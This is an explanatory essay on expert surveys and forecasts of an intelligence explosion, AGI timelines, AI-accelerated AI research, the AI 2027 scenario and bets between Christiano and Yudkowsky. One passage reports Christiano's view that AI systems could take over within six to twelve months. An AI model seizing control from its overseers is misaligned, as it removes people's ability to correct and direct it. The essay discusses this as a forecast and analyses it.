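AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about an intelligence explosion since 2016. The newest published answers are from October 2023, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results of its latest survey, run in 2024, as "coming soon" in October 2025. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading venues. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

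One question set out an argument. If AI systems did nearly all research and development, their improvements would speed up technology in general, including AI. Within five years, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents said how likely they thought the argument was to be broadly correct. Only 299 people received this question in 2023, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives their answers. The 2016 answers are from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017):

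| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

In both years, 29% of respondents put the chance above 60%. The answers had hardly changed after seven years of progress, including the release of ChatGPT.

The question is about speed, and it assumes that AI already does nearly all research and development, in every field from drug design to mining. Good's argument likewise began with a machine that could already do everything. Another 282 people estimated how likely machines were to become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years, and within thirty, of the date when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answers were 10% and 60%. Nobody asked either group whether an AI that had automated only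 its own research would go on to master other work, such as nursing.

The people who didn't reply may have had different views. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average researcher. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so the results probably aren't due to worried researchers being more likely to take part. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, which makes them a fairly good sample of the field but also means that most had not studied the question.

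Opinion has probably also moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, though the two surveys used different questions and samples.

### Every task but not every job

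Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
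| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is strange because an occupation is made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes it to economic deployment taking longer than developing the ability. But respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so this explanation holds only if they ignored the instruction.

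Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out differences in how they asked the questions. Before answering the question about occupations, people had estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may well make researchers more cautious about predicting machines that can do everything.

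Another change in wording also had a large effect. Respondents who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task said in 17 years. Others were asked how likely this was by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

### A newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The panel includes superforecasters, who have exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a strong professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could meet this definition even if household robots were still useless.

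Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert sees a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% between those years.

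The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. They therefore seem to expect a gap of twenty years or more between AI completing long software tasks and AI doing desk work in general. An AI could pass the software test and still be unable to run AI research, so this isn't quite a forecast against rapid spread.

The panel's short-term forecasts about software have been too cautious. Experts expected the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a top score of 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey ended.

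Mathematics also moved faster than the panel expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions, by 2040. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026. But companies concentrate their training on software and mathematics, so experts who underestimated progress in those fields may not be underestimating it in a field like carpentry.

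### The pilot on faster AI research

The most relevant forecasting study is one of the smallest. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and what would follow if it did.

The pilot measured progress by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has quadrupled. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

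| Median forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at month-long open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

The extreme events included world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Evidence that AI could do long research projects brought the two groups close to agreement on acceleration. But they still disagreed widely about its effects on the world, even when they assumed progress had become three or ten times as fast.

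Their written reasons suggest why. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had become generally capable. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected technical barriers, physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. So the two groups were largely disagreeing about whether AI gains would spread to every domain, but the pilot had no questions that isolated this. It asked about AI research, energy and disasters, but not about medicine, law or robotics. The medians are also unreliable, because there were eighteen participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

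### Scenarios and their revisions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of the most widely shared charts on AI progress in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It plots effective compute over time and labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler. If extended, the line reaches the level of an automated AI researcher by about 2027.

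Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI models to schoolchildren implies broad progress, because a child who moves up through school improves at every subject, and also at tying shoelaces and getting on with other children. He acknowledged that GPT-4 was uneven, but blamed most of its gaps on limitations that developers could easily remove. His forecast for AI research has held up better than the school comparison, since models now surpass expert groups on science questions while robots fail at most housework.

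AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes the steps more explicitly. Its *Takeoff Forecast* begins with a "superhuman coder", defined only by its ability to code for AI research. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these as it has human researchers, each coding 30 times as fast. A later stage is AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers. The last stage, AI that is far better than people at every cognitive task, comes only after AI has transformed AI research.

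The scenario's dates have changed twice, first to later and then to earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the median forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because of an improved model of how AI speeds up research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) returned to 2027 as the likely year for AI that can replace AI researchers, because METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that the acceleration was five months ahead of the original scenario.

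Others also revised their views that month. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had long argued for smooth progress, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. These forecasters were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. The METR report also contains no new evidence that gains reach distant domains.

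Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat advances in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate stages, and they expect the whole process to take decades. They also doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which AI can pass people and keep going. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. AI systems and professional forecasters were statistically tied in summer 2026, so that prediction still narrowly holds.

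Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a joint essay with AI 2027 authors. Both sides agreed that AI may soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks and still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI that could do everything people do would not be a normal technology. So unevenness in 2026 doesn't count against either side. They disagree about how long it will last. Slow adoption doesn't settle that disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it even if AI had become good at everything.

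### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go purely by playing against itself and became superhuman in three days. An earlier version had used separate neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, but AlphaGo Zero used one network for both. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the 2008 argument with Hanson. As he saw it, Hanson expected strong AI to need many components from many builders, but a single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design. Yudkowsky also emphasised how quickly the program had improved, which it did without redesigning itself.

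Hanson replied that one program built around one simple tool is little evidence of how much complexity a *broad* system needs. To judge that, he would look at the human brain, or at broad AI systems once they existed.

DeepMind's lead was short, as Facebook and a volunteer project had both built similar superhuman Go programs within about a year. Yudkowsky did better on simplicity, since large language models later turned out to have a fairly simple design. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores predictions from the wider debate, concludes that Hanson probably did slightly better overall.

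AlphaGo Zero could play only Go, so neither man's reading of it tested whether gains in one skill spread to others.

### The Olympiad medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky also tried to quantify their disagreement about sudden progress. After discussions in late 2021, Christiano recorded the predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

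It happened in July 2025, when models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had given this about twice the probability, which doubles the odds that he was the better guide. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now put that chance at about 67%, a modest change from 50%. Both had thought the medal unlikely, as had other forecasters. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

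The medal is weaker evidence of AI's ability than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond any system at the time. Christiano had estimated only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any year up to 2025, and both models failed to solve the hardest one in 2025.

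OpenAI's method matters more than its medal for judging whether AI gains spread across domains. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the model didn't rely on narrow methods made for the contest. If so, the same methods might work in other domains. But a result in mathematics alone can't show that they did, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had made no comparable predictions about areas such as law or household robots.

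Willison (2025) soon afterwards quoted a comment that comes closer to a test. The commenter wrote that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not on the horizon, and suggested that AI faced many of the same obstacles in mathematical research as in ordinary jobs, such as long-term planning, unclear rewards and missing training data. Sixteen months later, AI helped to prove the hypothesis. If the obstacles were the same, many of those jobs should now be within AI's reach too. But some of the obstacles may not have applied to mathematics, since proofs are easy to check.

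### Predicting which domains come first

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys forecast when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks in different domains, from folding laundry to publishing a machine-learning paper, with about 250 estimates for each task. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. AI has since solved dozens of such problems. So researchers misjudged the order in which domains would advance as well as the speed, perhaps because they ranked tasks by how hard people find them rather than by how easily a program can check the result.

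Most other forecasts combine many domains in a single date or scenario. The extended Epoch index is an exception because it has a separate catch-up date for visual puzzles. *Introducing LEAP* describes a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes every software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. It later corrected the description, explaining that panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose the scenario as the closest to reality. Under either description, the figure doesn't measure how likely AI is to master software without curing cancer, since the scenario includes both.
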